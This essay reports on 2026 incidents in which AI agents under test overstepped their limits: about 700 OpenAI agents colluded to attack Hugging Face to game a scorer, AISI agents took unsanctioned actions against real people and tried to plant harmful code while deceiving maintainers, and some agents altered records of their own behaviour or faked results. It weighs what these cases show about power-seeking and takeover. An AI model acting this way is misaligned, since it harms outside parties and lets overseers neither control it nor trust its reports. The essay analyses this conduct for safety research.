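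### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the computer security skills of tens of thousands of agents. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack with help from Redwood Research, another safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. The agents wanted to trick the scorer into passing them. They could already produce answers it would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they had got those answers.

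Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that deceiving humans rarely seemed to be the agents' goal. Some joined the attack for other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task or obtaining login details they could share. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that the company described as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5%.

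Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. An agent that valued its own survival above everything else would not have done this. But as Bostrom has remarked, a program with many copies loses little when one stops, so this does not show that the agents would have let someone shut them all down.

The investigators relied on about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned, and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that often made mistakes. A model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences the model, but the agents' reasoning and behaviour mostly pointed to the same motive. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

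### Nineteen actions that nobody had authorised

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests that month. It had set agents a difficult security problem on a simulated network and let them use the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the people who ran it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm.

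| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. We cannot infer from these figures how often the models would do so elsewhere, because AISI had switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and used things that earlier ones had left for them.

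AISI concludes that the agents acted this way to complete their task. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led them to believe that they couldn't succeed by permitted means. But other agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI has mixed evidence about when the agents knew that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thought its victims were fictional would be less alarming than one that knew they were real, although the harm would be the same.

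In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. So more capable models have not reliably been more restrained. But Astra may differ from those models in persistence as well as intelligence, and we can't determine which caused the increase by comparing finished models.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. This shows that the July attacks were not freak events. However, we can't calculate how often such incidents happen without knowing how many times people used these agents.

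### Borrowing the ladder or changing the locks

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The name suits a system that does what someone asked by means that person would have forbidden. But the same break-in may serve very different aims. One system may break in to get something it needs for a task, and another to take control and keep it.

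In both incidents, the agents seem to have acted mostly to complete a particular task or score well on it. AISI says that none of its agents tried to escape from their test environment or attack AISI's own systems. Nobody has reported that an agent in either incident was trying to gain lasting control over people. A reader of Planned Obsolescence, an AI blog where one of the METR investigators discussed the attack, suggests that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information helped it do so.

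This is only partly reassuring, because the investigators at OpenAI looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agents' motives may have been different at those times. In the period the investigators examined, agents also tried to alter the records of their own behaviour. They did so to pass a test, but the same ability would be useful to a system that wanted lasting control.

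Omohundro's chess robot likewise broke into computers because this would help it win, not because it wanted control for its own sake. The agents of 2026 are real examples of a narrow goal leading capable systems to seek access, allies and influence over their overseers. They support the first of Thorstad's three claims, that power is useful for many goals, and give some support to the second, that many agents would pursue it. They are not an example of the third, that agents would pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose its own.

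Whether an AI agent has a reason to keep its access to a computer may depend partly on the length of its task. An agent that needs access for one afternoon has no reason to keep it afterwards, but an agent with the same values and an open-ended job might.

### What a clean record would prove

In the Hugging Face attack, some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. A far more capable system would understand human rules better, but the attack suggests that understanding them would not be enough to make it follow them.

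It is harder to learn from what the agents did not do. Suppose that AISI's 122 runs had been independent and equally risky. Observing no attempt to escape would then be compatible with an escape rate of up to about 2.4% per run, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no attempts at all:

$$(1 - 0.024)^{122} \approx 0.05$$

At a rate of 2.4%, a million runs would produce about 24,000 attempts. More tests without an attempt would lower the 2.4% limit, but only for systems and conditions similar to those tested. A superintelligence might learn in a new way, have goals that no present model has, and work where nobody could check what it was doing.

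Present agents also have little chance of taking control of anything for long, and human reviewers still catch some of their attempts. The investigator wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. A system that would try to take control only when it was likely to succeed would have a clean record until then.
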